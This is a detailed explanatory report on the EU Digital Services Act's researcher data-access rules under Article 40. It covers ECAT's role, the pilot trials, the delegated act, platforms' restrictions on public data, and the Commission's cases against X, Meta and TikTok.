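# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and researcher access to platform data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

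## The Digital Services Act, ECAT and the making of the access rules

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 European Union regulation on the duties of online intermediaries, including social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The largest services have the heaviest duties. One of these, in Article 40, is to give researchers data for studying the harm the services may do to society. Before the DSA, researchers had only the data that companies volunteered. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote the detailed rules for access to non-public data, and national authorities decide who receives it. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), a scientific team within the Commission, provides technical support for enforcing the DSA and has explained the access rules to researchers since 2023.

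### Services, risks and coordinators

The Commission designates a service as a "very large online platform" (VLOP) or "very large online search engine" (VLOSE) when the service reaches about 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population. The Commission also enforces the rules against the services it designates (Peers, 2026).

The European Commission made its first designations on 25 April 2023, naming 17 platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, Wikipedia and Amazon's store, and two search engines, Google Search and Bing (*Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines*, 2023). Temu, Shein, WhatsApp and others followed. Stripchat, a pornography site, left the list after its user numbers fell below the threshold. In the latest round, on 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms, bringing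 the total to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with Article 40 and the other extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. For ChatGPT, the duties apply to the search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, and the 159.1 million users that OpenAI reported are users of search. It is therefore unclear how much data about the rest of the chatbot a researcher could request.

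The research itself must concern a "systemic risk", a harm on the list in Article 34 of the DSA, or the measures that a platform takes against one. The list covers:

- the spread of illegal content;
- damage to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination;
- damage to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

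Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that supervises the DSA in that country. The most important one for vetted access is the coordinator of establishment, in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland. On the European Commission's list of November 2026, the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, is responsible for 17 of the 28 services, including ChatGPT, and the Dutch one for six, including Reddit and Roblox. A sociologist in Lisbon who wants TikTok's internal data therefore depends on a decision by the Irish coordinator.

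Researchers have two routes to data:

- **Public-data access**, under Article 40(12), covers what is visible on a service's interface. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, request it directly from the platform.
- **Vetted access**, under Article 40(4), covers non-public data, such as records of what individual users saw. Researchers apply for one specific project, and the coordinator of establishment decides whether to send the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data.

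### What ECAT does, and who decides

ECAT opened in Seville on 18 April 2023, a week before the first designations, according to the European Commission's *DSA enforcement* (2023). It belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and works closely with DG CONNECT, the Commission department that enforces the DSA. At the launch, the Commission planned for ECAT to analyse the platforms' transparency reports and risk assessments and to inspect their systems "whenever required by the Commission", as the IAPP's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opens* (2023) reported. ECAT's *About ECAT* (2026) also lists research into the effects of platforms' algorithms. The centre's remit includes advising on procedures for access to data as well.

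ECAT has no decision-making power, so it cannot approve a researcher, order a platform to release a dataset or impose a fine. According to the Joint Research Centre, the centre contributes expertise to supervision and enforcement, which are exclusively the Commission's role.

The Commission, ECAT and the national coordinators share the work on vetted access. The Commission drafted and adopted the delegated act, the secondary legislation that sets the procedure, after consulting the European Board for Digital Services, on which the coordinators sit. ECAT advises and explains. The Commission also hosts the DSA data access portal, a website for filing and handling applications; the data do not pass through it. Researchers may apply to the coordinator in their own country, which adds an initial assessment, but only the coordinator of establishment can grant the application. The Commission is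 also responsible for fines, and it fined X €120 million in December 2025.

Most of ECAT's own documented work on data access is explanatory. In December 2023 it published its first answers to frequent questions, covering who could apply, on what subjects and to which authority. ECAT also told researchers that vetted access would have to wait for the delegated act, then due in 2024. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), published on 3 July 2025 and updated on 29 October, is much more detailed and explains the portal, the deadlines, the forms that access can take and what happens when a platform objects. It also links to the application form, and researchers who took part in one of the trials of the system cite the page when they mention the portal.

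Talks accompanied the written guidance. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) announced a tutorial on data access for 19 June 2025 at UMAP, a computing conference in New York, with its researcher Erasmo Purificato attending in person and colleagues joining remotely. An hour-long session followed on 23 June at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, where ECAT stressed that researchers from anywhere in the world may apply. On 2 October, João Vinagre of ECAT presented the delegated act in a webinar hosted by EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit working on disinformation.

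There is little public evidence that ECAT had a technical role in writing the rules or building the portal. Neither the delegated act nor the Commission's announcement of it mentions ECAT, and the published accounts of the two trials do not list it among the participants. ECAT's staff may well have advised colleagues in DG CONNECT without public credit, since the centre exists to give such advice.

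### The first trial

Article 40 left it to the Commission to set the technical conditions for vetted access. On 25 April 2023, the day of the first designations, the Commission opened a call for evidence on what data researchers needed and how applications should work. It closed on 31 May with 133 contributions.

In October 2023, before there was a draft of the access rules, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded hub for research on disinformation, began to rehearse vetted access with real institutions. *Report on the EDMO DSA Data Access Pilot* (Tromble and de Vreese, 2024) is the organisers' own account, as Tromble chaired the pilot. The participants included Meta, TikTok, and researchers from the Institut Mines-Télécom in France and the University of Amsterdam. The authorities about to become coordinators in France, the Netherlands and Ireland also took part, as did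 those countries' data protection authorities. A French secure data centre, CASD, was to hold the data. One scholar played the head of an independent body that gathered expert opinions on the applications.

The exercise was easier than a real data access request in one respect, because EDMO agreed with the companies in advance which data they would supply, and the researchers had to fit their questions to that data. Meta offered individual-level records of how Facebook users viewed and engaged with posts that linked to outside websites. TikTok offered individual users' reports of content and the outcome of each report. Both companies replaced user identities with random codes.

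Vetting went fairly well at first. The French and Dutch authorities each checked an application, received favourable expert opinions, approved it and passed it to Ireland. The pilot stalled there because of staff changes and bad timing at the Irish authority, overstretched data protection authorities, and logistical trouble between Amsterdam and CASD. The Irish authority never issued the mock reasoned requests that the plan called for.

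Delivery of the data caused more trouble than vetting. TikTok wanted a contract directly with the researchers, and the parties negotiated over security duties, liability for data breaches and what to do if an analysis revealed sensitive traits. At least one researcher refused to sign, and the team never received the TikTok data. The team did receive data from Meta, which contracted only with CASD. This spared the researchers a negotiation, but Meta refused to show them the contract. Meta first offered 30 days of access, citing its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, then conceded that the settlement did not require that limit and allowed 90. The researchers still ran out of time, and the few checks they completed suggested that some data were missing.

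The participants also ran into what they called a "chicken and egg dilemma", in which applicants have to assess the privacy risks of data that nobody has yet prepared. For example, a researcher might request users' birth years, as inferred by the platform's algorithms, and propose strict safeguards because such detail could identify people. The platform might then reply that it keeps only broad age bands, for which lighter safeguards would be enough. Even in the pilot, where both companies had supplied codebooks describing every variable, the researchers did not know how many users the datasets would contain. Tromble and de Vreese therefore wanted applicants to be able to revise their risk assessments after approval.

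Two applications from well-resourced universities are a small sample, and both companies volunteered. If anything, these conditions make the failures more significant, because a less cooperative platform could raise the same objections over contracts and access periods.

### What each side wanted from the draft

The Commission published its draft on 29 October 2024, "after many months of delay", according to *Researcher access to platform data* (2024), the DSA Observatory's account of a workshop of researchers and lawyers. Feedback was due by 26 November, but the Commission extended the deadline to 10 December. It received 109 contributions, mainly from researchers, coordinators and businesses. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, issued its opinion on 4 December.

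EDMO submitted its pilot report as feedback on the draft, which gave the coordinator of establishment 21 working days to decide on a complete application. Tromble and de Vreese considered this unrealistic because fewer than half of the 15 experts approached for reviews during the pilot had been available. They proposed 60 days. They also asked that reasoned requests give guidance on contracts, and that researchers be able to request mediation themselves, for instance when the data turn out to be faulty.

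Civil society organisations worried more about who would qualify and what they could request. *DRI's Feedback to the Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (2024), by Democracy Reporting International with contributions from three other organisations, called for explicit recognition of civil society research as "scientific research", since vetted access is open only to people affiliated with a research organisation. DRI wanted platforms to publish the detailed structure of their data and the text to make clear that researchers could also request unlisted data. It also asked for a simple way to appeal against a coordinator's refusal and a guaranteed place for the lead researcher in any mediation.

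It is harder to establish what the platforms wanted, because the best evidence comes from researchers who met them and who are a party to the dispute, not neutral observers. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, report that company representatives were reluctant, to varying degrees, to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them. Pierri and colleagues object that industry research tends to favour industry, and they recall that some platforms alluded to legal action against researchers.

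### From draft to final text

The European Commission made three changes that bear directly on these requests when it revised its draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2024), into *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025).

The first concerns what platforms must publish about their data. The draft required only an overview of a "data inventory", with examples of datasets. The final text requires a data catalogue that describes the data assets, their structure and their metadata, and platforms must update it regularly. The act's explanatory recitals add that the catalogue need not be exhaustive and does not limit what researchers may request. That is close to what DRI wanted, although it also allows platforms to leave data out of the catalogue.

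The coordinator of establishment now has 80 working days from submission, or about 16 weeks, to check an application and decide on it, instead of five working days to check that it was complete and 21 to decide. This is much longer than even EDMO proposed.

The Commission also softened a condition that might have blocked many applications. Under the draft, applicants had to explain why they could not do the project by other means, such as using data from other sources. DRI had objected that platforms often delay or ignore requests for public data, so a source that nominally exists may be unusable. The final text instead requires that access be necessary and proportionate, and under the recitals applicants can cite the poor quality or unreliability of another source as a reason to request the data anyway.

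Several requests did not make it into the final text, which contains no appeal procedure for researchers and does not expressly mention civil society research. Only a platform can ask for mediation, and the lead researcher takes part only if the coordinator of establishment invites them. Platforms did not get everything they asked for either. The coordinator still considers trade secrets when choosing the conditions of access, but under the recitals commercial considerations may change the means of access and are not a ground for automatic refusal. No provision of the act allows a platform to run the analysis in the researchers' place.

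### The second trial and entry into force

The other trial was an 18-month pilot that brought researchers together with DG CONNECT and several national coordinators. The European Research Council, the EU's funding body for basic research, supported it. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reported that the pilot had tested the rules and would go on to test the portal.

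Drawing on their experience of this pilot, Pierri and colleagues expected the first applications to move slowly because researchers focus on method and evidence, while regulators and data protection officers focus on liability. They also note that grant applications often require access to data, but without a grant many researchers cannot afford the time and legal help needed to apply for access. Their proposed remedies include standard data-sharing agreements, a common classification of datasets by sensitivity, and training for coordinators and university data protection officers. Their article is a commentary and does not report how many test applications were made or datasets delivered, so it is better evidence of the obstacles participants saw than of how well the procedure worked.

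The Board for Digital Services endorsed a plan for how coordinators would cooperate on vetting on 27 June 2025, and the Commission adopted the delegated act on 1 July. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had three months to object. The EU's Official Journal published the act on 9 October, and it entered into force on 29 October, two and a half years after the call for evidence opened. Researchers could apply through the portal from that day, and Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions in late February 2026.

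## Publicly accessible data: what platforms must open and how they have restricted it

Article 40(12), which covers access to public data, has bound the first designated services since late August 2023, four months after their designation, and did not depend on the delegated act. Researchers apply directly to the platform rather than through a coordinator, so this route should be quicker than vetted access. However, the platform decides who qualifies and what counts as "public", at least until the Commission or a court intervenes.

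### What Article 40(12) requires

A platform must give eligible researchers access "without undue delay" to data that are publicly accessible in its online interface, including real-time data where technically possible. The article sets no deadline in days. Researchers must meet four conditions:

- they are independent of commercial interests;
- they disclose who funds the research;
- they can keep the data secure and protect personal data, and they explain how;
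- the data and the time period they ask for are necessary and proportionate.

Researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU. Since non-profit bodies qualify, an election-monitoring charity can request public data even if it does not count as a research organisation and so cannot apply for vetted access. A reporter at a commercial newspaper has a weaker claim because applicants must be independent of commercial interests.

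The DSA does not define "publicly accessible". Recital 98 gives examples: interactions with content from public pages, public groups and public figures, including how often users saw a post and how many reacted, shared or commented. When the EU adopted the law in 2022, a tool that closely matched this description already existed.

### CrowdTangle and its replacement

CrowdTangle was a dashboard for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought the company behind it in 2016 and offered the tool free to newsrooms, and later to fact-checkers, academics and election monitors. Users could list the pages of every candidate in an election, watch new posts arrive, rank them by likes, shares and comments, and download the results. They could also see which public pages and groups had shared a given link. For most posts, the tool did not show how many people had seen them.

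That gap led to a quarrel after Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, began publishing daily CrowdTangle lists in 2020 of the Facebook link posts with the most engagement. Right-wing commentators often dominated the lists, and Facebook executives objected that engagement was a poor guide to what people saw. The company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and closed the tool to new users in January 2022. In March 2024 the company, by then renamed Meta, announced that it would shut CrowdTangle down on 14 August.

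Meta said it was closing CrowdTangle because the tool gave an incomplete picture of its services and because it wanted to concentrate on a newer tool, the Meta Content Library. Many researchers suspected the real reason was that CrowdTangle had become embarrassing. Roose's 2021 reporting on arguments inside Facebook gives the suspicion some support, although those arguments took place three years before the closure. In an open letter coordinated by the Mozilla Foundation, more than a hundred organisations asked Meta to keep CrowdTangle running until January 2025 so that it would cover the US elections, but Meta closed it on schedule.

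The Content Library, which Meta opened widely in November 2023, is a searchable archive with a web interface and an API that lets researchers' own programs query the data. It is better than CrowdTangle in some respects, since it includes view counts for posts and the text of comments. But applicants must go through a university data archive in Michigan, and commercial newsrooms, which were among CrowdTangle's main users, generally do not qualify.

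Researchers who gain access to Meta's library work under tighter conditions. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that API users must analyse the data inside a controlled online environment and need Meta's written approval to link it with any other dataset. The library also replaces Facebook's and Instagram's own post identifiers with new ones and cannot look up a post by its web address, so an election monitor who is sent a link has to find the post another way. Meta responds that the library is more comprehensive than CrowdTangle was and that it has kept expanding it. The second claim is true, as the changes to its rules on small accounts show.

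### X and TikTok

Twitter, as X was then called, had been the most generous of the large platforms. Its academic programme let approved researchers collect up to ten million posts a month at no charge. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access. Plans large enough for serious research reportedly started at $42,000 a month. X later added an application form for researchers relying on the DSA, but its terms of service banned scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. For researchers whom X turned down, paying was therefore the only permitted way to collect public posts at scale.

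TikTok, by contrast, opened its research API to Europeans in July 2023. Complaints about the API mostly concern data quality. Carlos Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found in 2025 that it returned no metadata for about one in eight videos that users had donated to their project, for no apparent reason. Earlier audits that Bekavac and Mayer review found view counts well below those on the live app. TikTok warns that the API's statistics can lag by up to ten days.

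According to Bekavac and Mayer, the European Commission's *Status Report* (2024) on access mechanisms documents unexplained rejections, waits of weeks or months for access, and platforms that ask to see draft publications before release.

### What users see and what researchers get

Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, tried to measure how much is missing. They ran two "sockpuppets", fake accounts they controlled, that mainly interacted with political content. One scrolled Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The other scrolled TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, before the German federal election. Both feeds recommend only posts from public accounts. Software recorded everything the platforms sent to the browser, which came to more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours. Between March and June 2025, the researchers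 looked for the same posts through the two research APIs.

Researchers could reportedly reach about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For the posts they could reach, the APIs supplied 17% of the metadata fields on TikTok and 42% on Instagram.

The Instagram figure matches the effect of a rule that gave full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta dropped that rule on 11 November 2024, five days after the Instagram collection ended. On TikTok, 23% of the collected posts had gone offline by 4 March 2025, so most of the missing quarter may no longer have been on TikTok, though the study does not break down the losses by cause. The metadata percentages rest on even weaker evidence. The TikTok one comes from another team's comparison in July 2023, and the Instagram one comes from a single post, for which the browser received 236 fields and the API offered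 100.

The count of fields also depends on a generous definition of public data, which includes everything sent to a user's device, even if it never appears on screen. Some of the hidden fields would be valuable to researchers, since their names suggest fact-checking labels, content warnings or limits on sharing. Others are probably technical data of little use to researchers. Article 40(12) refers to data accessible "in their online interface", so a platform could reasonably argue that it excludes fields users never see.

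The study is most useful for its detail, which shows where the meaning of "publicly accessible" is really in dispute.

**Small accounts.** Meta lowered its follower threshold from 25,000 to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. In the Instagram sample, those thresholds would exclude 49%, 11% and 2.5% of posts respectively. Anyone can view a public account with 80 followers, so the article's wording appears to cover it. Meta's old cutoff was hard to defend on any reading, because its own algorithm was recommending accounts below the cutoff to strangers. The argument for some threshold is that people with a few dozen followers may not think of their posts as public. TikTok has no threshold but leaves out users under 18. Their posts made up less than 1% of the sample, but the exclusion matters much more to researchers studying risks to minors.

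Comments under a public post are also visible, and the Content Library includes them, but Meta limits retrieval to 500,000 comments in any seven days. The ten most discussed posts in the sockpuppet data had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each, so a team studying harassment of politicians could use up its weekly quota on one or two posts.

The text of Article 40 favours the platforms on deleted posts, since these are no longer publicly accessible. TikTok and Meta go further and make researchers erase their own copies. TikTok requires them to refresh their datasets at least every 30 days, and Meta circulates lists of posts to delete. This protects people who change their minds about what they wrote, but it also removes evidence, because platforms take down the kind of content that risk researchers study. At the last check, 54% of the political TikTok posts were still online, compared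 with 79% of the others, and at least a third of the missing posts had passed 100,000 plays. Bekavac and Mayer want researcher access to include deleted posts. That would probably require a change in the law, with an exception for ordinary users who withdraw their own posts.

**View counts and real-time data.** Recital 98 mentions data on how often users saw a post, so view counts are covered where the interface shows them. The usual problem is that the data is out of date. Meta refreshes the count for a recent post about once a day if it is gaining views and every five to seven days otherwise. New TikTok videos can take 48 hours to reach the API, and posts from new Facebook and Instagram accounts can take up to four days. Stories and live streams have usually disappeared by then, so researchers do not get them. Platforms show users the same material instantly, so it is difficult to argue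 that faster access is technically impossible.

Article 40(12) does not mention scraping, but the recital states that platforms should not prevent eligible researchers from using publicly accessible data, and the Commission has treated X's contractual ban on scraping as a breach. On that reading, the article protects scraping by researchers who meet the four conditions, although they must still obey data protection law. No EU court has confirmed this reading, and Bekavac and Mayer ask for an explicit permission. Such permission matters because researchers need independently collected data to check the APIs, as Bekavac and Mayer did in their own study.

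### The platforms' case for restriction

The platforms' main argument is privacy, and their main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz to gather data on up to 87 million Facebook users and passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Most of those users had never taken the quiz, but Facebook's rules at the time let apps collect information about a user's friends. The scandal broke in 2018 and led to a $5 billion settlement between Facebook and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Since then companies have had good reason to fear being blamed if a researcher misuses data.

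The other argument for restricting access is security, and European regulators have given it some support. In 2022 the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €265 million after scrapers had matched phone numbers to hundreds of millions of Facebook profiles. TikTok made a similar point in October 2025. It said that demands to ease its safeguards put the DSA in direct tension with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and asked regulators to explain how to reconcile the two.

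Both scandals, however, involved data that ordinary visitors could not read off a page, whereas Article 40(12) covers only what the interface already shows. The article also makes data security a condition of access. Meta has overstated its legal constraints before. In 2021 it cited the FTC settlement when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising, but the FTC replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Bekavac and Mayer add that commercial scraping firms routinely extract richer data than academics may use. They suggest that platforms could let approved projects connect from registered accounts or internet addresses to tell researchers from data thieves.

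Still, collecting posts in bulk creates a risk that reading them one at a time does not, because combining scattered remarks can reveal someone's politics or health. That risk is a reason for security conditions, but a much weaker reason for outdated view counts or unexplained gaps in the data.

### The Commission's cases

In January 2024 the Commission asked 17 designated services how they were giving researchers access to public data. Its formal cases have since progressed quite differently.

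The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, the Commission's first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for poor researcher access, and the rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and a deficient advertising archive. Bekavac and Mayer wrongly describe the whole sum as a penalty for poor researcher access. The Commission objected to X's ban on independent data collection, including scraping, and to needless obstacles in the application process for data access. It gave X 90 working days to submit a plan to fix these data access problems.

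X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, in cases T-114/26 and T-121/26. In September 2026 the US government applied to intervene on their side. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the case is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court. The department's objections concern jurisdiction and the Commission's decision to hold Musk and his other companies liable along with X. The court could annul the fine on those grounds without deciding whether researchers may scrape. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

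The Chinese marketplace AliExpress settled a case that the Commission opened in March 2024. In June 2025, the Commission made a set of the company's commitments legally binding, including one on researchers' access to public data. Breaking a binding commitment can itself lead to a fine. The Commission opened a case against another marketplace, Temu, in October 2024. That case also covers researcher access, but the preliminary findings of July 2025 dealt with illegal products.

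The Commission opened its case against Meta on 30 April 2024, five weeks before the European Parliament elections, partly because it suspected that Meta was withdrawing CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring elections in real time, without an adequate replacement. Meta responded in May with 27 public CrowdTangle dashboards, one for each member state, but shut them down in August along with the rest of CrowdTangle. Two days after the closure, the Commission demanded information about what would replace them.

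Two parts of the case now bear on research. The first, concerning the missing election-monitoring tool, was still open on 30 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The second concerns Article 40(12). On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) summarises the Commission's objections as burdensome procedures and tools that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its data access tools to meet the DSA's requirements.

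More than a year later, that finding has led to neither a fine nor a settlement. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation, which were the subject of other findings issued the same day in October 2025 as the one on researcher access. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the findings on researcher access remain unresolved. Three days after accepting the commitments, the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements.

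**TikTok.** The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and issued its preliminary finding on data access on the same day as Meta's. TikTok replied that it had given almost 1,000 research teams access through its tools, but that figure does not address the complaint that the data were incomplete. TikTok settled a separate case on advertising transparency in December 2025. The Commission's latest finding against it, in November 2026, concerns the "rabbit hole" effect of its For You feed.

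### Going to court in Berlin

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), the Berlin non-profit that had lobbied over the draft delegated act, asked X for access to public posts to study the German election of 23 February 2025, and X refused. Rather than wait for the Commission, DRI applied to the Berlin Regional Court for an urgent order with the Society for Civil Rights, a German litigation group. The court granted the order on 6 February, requiring X to provide access until just after the vote. X contested it, and in May the court dismissed the application because DRI had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent.

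DRI tried again before Hungary's April 2026 election, and in February Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to give it access to public data on the campaign. Such an order helps only one organisation with one election, but it can arrive within weeks, whereas the Commission took two years to decide against X. It is uncertain whether researchers across the EU can rely on this route because, as Peers noted in October 2026, the case law has not yet settled whether private parties may enforce the DSA against the largest platforms in court, alongside the Commission.

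## Vetted access to non-public data: the delegated act step by step

Public posts and view counts show what circulates on a platform but rarely explain why a particular user saw it. Article 40(4) gives "vetted researchers" a way to get the internal records that could explain it. The coordinator of establishment, not the platform, decides who qualifies. The DSA sets the conditions for researchers and the grounds on which a platform may object, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), the delegated act, sets out the procedure.

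### Who counts as a vetted researcher

Under Article 40(8), applicants must meet the four conditions for public-data access, which concern independence, funding, data security and proportionality. They must also demonstrate that:

- they belong to a research organisation;
- their research will add to knowledge of systemic risks or of measures against them;
- they will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

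The coordinator "shall" approve researchers who meet all seven conditions, so it has no general discretion to refuse them, but it has plenty of room to judge what is proportionate.

The DSA uses the definition of a research organisation in the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which covers universities, institutes and other bodies whose primary goal is research and which work on a non-profit basis, reinvest their profits in research or have a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. Recital 97 of the DSA adds civil society organisations that do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. A group such as Democracy Reporting International can therefore still qualify even though the delegated act does not mention civil society, but it must show that its work is scientific.

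Approval covers one project and one request for data. According to *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, researchers need a new application to use the same data in another project, to add a colleague to the team or to keep access beyond the agreed period. They also need a separate application for each platform, even within a single project.

### What they can request

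Recital 13 of the delegated act gives examples of the data that researchers can request:

- users' profiles, their networks of contacts, and histories of what each person saw and engaged with;
- data on recommendations, including the data used to personalise them;
- data on advertising, such as targeting, profiling and the price of a click;
- results of tests on new features;
- records of content moderation, including archives of moderated posts and accounts and logs of changes to the systems;
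- prices, quantities and characteristics of goods sold through a marketplace.

The list is open-ended. Recital 97 of the DSA, in the text that the Council of the EU put up for adoption in September 2022, also mentions how many people viewed a post before the platform removed it. Researchers with vetted access can therefore get some of the deleted material that they lose under the public-data rules.

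Applicants must justify requesting data that they could get elsewhere. For instance, a team that wants moderation records should explain why it cannot use the DSA Transparency Database, a public record of platforms' moderation decisions. A good reason might be that the team needs the posts themselves. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency points researchers to a dashboard, an API and analysis software for the database.

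### Finding the data and filing the application

In an invented example of the procedure, a university team in Ghent that studies teenagers' sleep wants the results of an A/B test run by a video platform with its EU base in Dublin. The platform showed a randomly chosen group of users under 18 a reminder to take a break after an hour, showed another group the ordinary feed, and compared how long each group kept watching. Because the platform assigned the groups at random, the results can show whether the reminder changed behaviour, which outsiders could hardly establish by watching the feed.

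The team starts with the platform's data catalogue. Article 6 of the delegated act requires each platform to publish one, along with a contact point, a link to the portal and suggested conditions of access for the listed data. The catalogue should include data on the risks that the platform identified in its annual risk assessment and on its measures against them, which ought to cover a test of a break reminder. If the test is missing, the team can still request it. The DSA also requires platforms to publish their risk assessments and audit reports, though with confidential passages removed, and these may mention the test. The application needs to name specific variables only "where possible", which is sensible because applicants have not seen the data.

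The researchers then create accounts on the DSA data access portal and file the application there. The portal connects to AGORA, the system the coordinators use to share information. Researchers, platforms and coordinators exchange documents through these systems and receive automatic notices as a case advances.

The team can apply to the Belgian coordinator or directly to the Irish one. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU researchers to apply at home because the regulator expects many applications. The Belgian coordinator would forward the file with its initial assessment, but the Irish one would still decide. Applying in Belgium should not take longer, because the act defines an application as one filed with either coordinator, so the 80 working days for a decision appear to start when the team files there. However, Coimisiún na Meán assesses documents only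 in English or Irish. A team from outside the EU has no home coordinator and must apply to the Irish one.

### What the coordinator checks

Article 8 of the delegated act lists the documents applicants need to show that they meet the DSA's conditions. Each member of the Ghent team must show a link to the university, such as an employment contract, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish the results. According to Coimisiún na Meán, disclosing a commercial interest does not make a researcher independent of it. The team must also give the source, amount and duration of its funding, and may list a grant that is still under review. This option partly eases the circular funding problem that Pierri and colleagues described, but the team still has to prepare the application at its own expense.

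Necessity and proportionality are probably the hardest part. A table of average viewing times would show whether the reminder works overall, but not whether it works on the heaviest users, who may be the ones losing sleep. The team needs individual records for that, but it can strengthen its case by limiting the request to eight weeks of data from two countries, with codes in place of names and broad video topics instead of full viewing histories.

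The application must identify the risks to privacy, security and confidentiality and explain how the team will reduce them. Coimisiún na Meán recommends a data protection impact assessment even when it is unclear whether the law requires one. The coordinator may consult independent experts, who must declare that they have no ties to the platform or the applicants.

### The data protection basis for each side

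Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, so the platform and the university each need their own.

The platform's legal basis is the more straightforward one. According to recital 30 of the delegated act, Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation within the meaning of Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, which covers any processing the platform needs to do to supply the data in the reasoned request. For sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, the recital relies on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. This answers much of TikTok's complaint about a conflict between the DSA and the GDPR, at least for vetted access. The platform must still obey the rest of the GDPR, including its rules on security.

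Researchers can rely on two legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR, and under recital 15 the coordinator checks which one they invoke. A public university will often rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest, if the law tasks it with research. A private non-profit is more likely to need Article 6(1)(f), on legitimate interests. For sensitive data, both also need an exception for substantial public interest or scientific research.

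*Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national data protection authorities, set out three conditions for relying on legitimate interests. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. There must be no less intrusive method reasonably available that would work as well. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the researchers' interest. This last condition would be demanding if a non-profit made the Ghent team's request, because the GDPR gives particular weight to children's interests. Requesting limited data and analysing it in a secure place would count in the non-profit's favour.

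The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September 2026, have no section on Article 40. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) acknowledged that respondents had noticed the gap and said it would deal with the subject separately. The delegated act merely allows coordinators to consult data protection authorities, but in the guidelines the EDPB considers that regulators should consult each other when a case requires one to judge compliance with rules that the other supervises. A coordinator that has doubts about an applicant's legal basis would therefore be unwise to decide without consulting the data protection authority.

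The meaning of "scientific research" may change too. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) explains that a pending reform, the Digital Omnibus, would add a definition to the GDPR for the first time, and that other EU laws could come to rely on it. The DSA takes its definition of "research organisation" from the copyright directive, which uses the term "scientific research" without defining it. A narrow definition of scientific research could therefore hurt civil society applicants in particular. Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026 ahead of negotiations on the final text, argues for defining research by its nature and methods rather than its expected contribution to innovation.

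### The reasoned request and delivery

If the application succeeds, the Irish coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request with a summary of the application, the dates on which access must begin and end, and the access modalities, meaning the technical, legal and organisational conditions. The coordinator also publishes an overview on the portal with the research topic, the platform, the data requested and the modalities. Later applicants can see what a coordinator has already approved, and another team could use the overview to request the same data and check the results. Coimisiún na Meán will not publish details of rejected applications on the portal, so applicants learn less about what fails.

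The coordinator decides how the data reach the researchers. It considers the platform's suggestions, which are not binding, as well as trade secrets and the security of the service. The simplest method is transmission, where the team downloads files or queries an interface and keeps its own copy of the data. The alternative is a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system in which the team analyses the data without taking them away.

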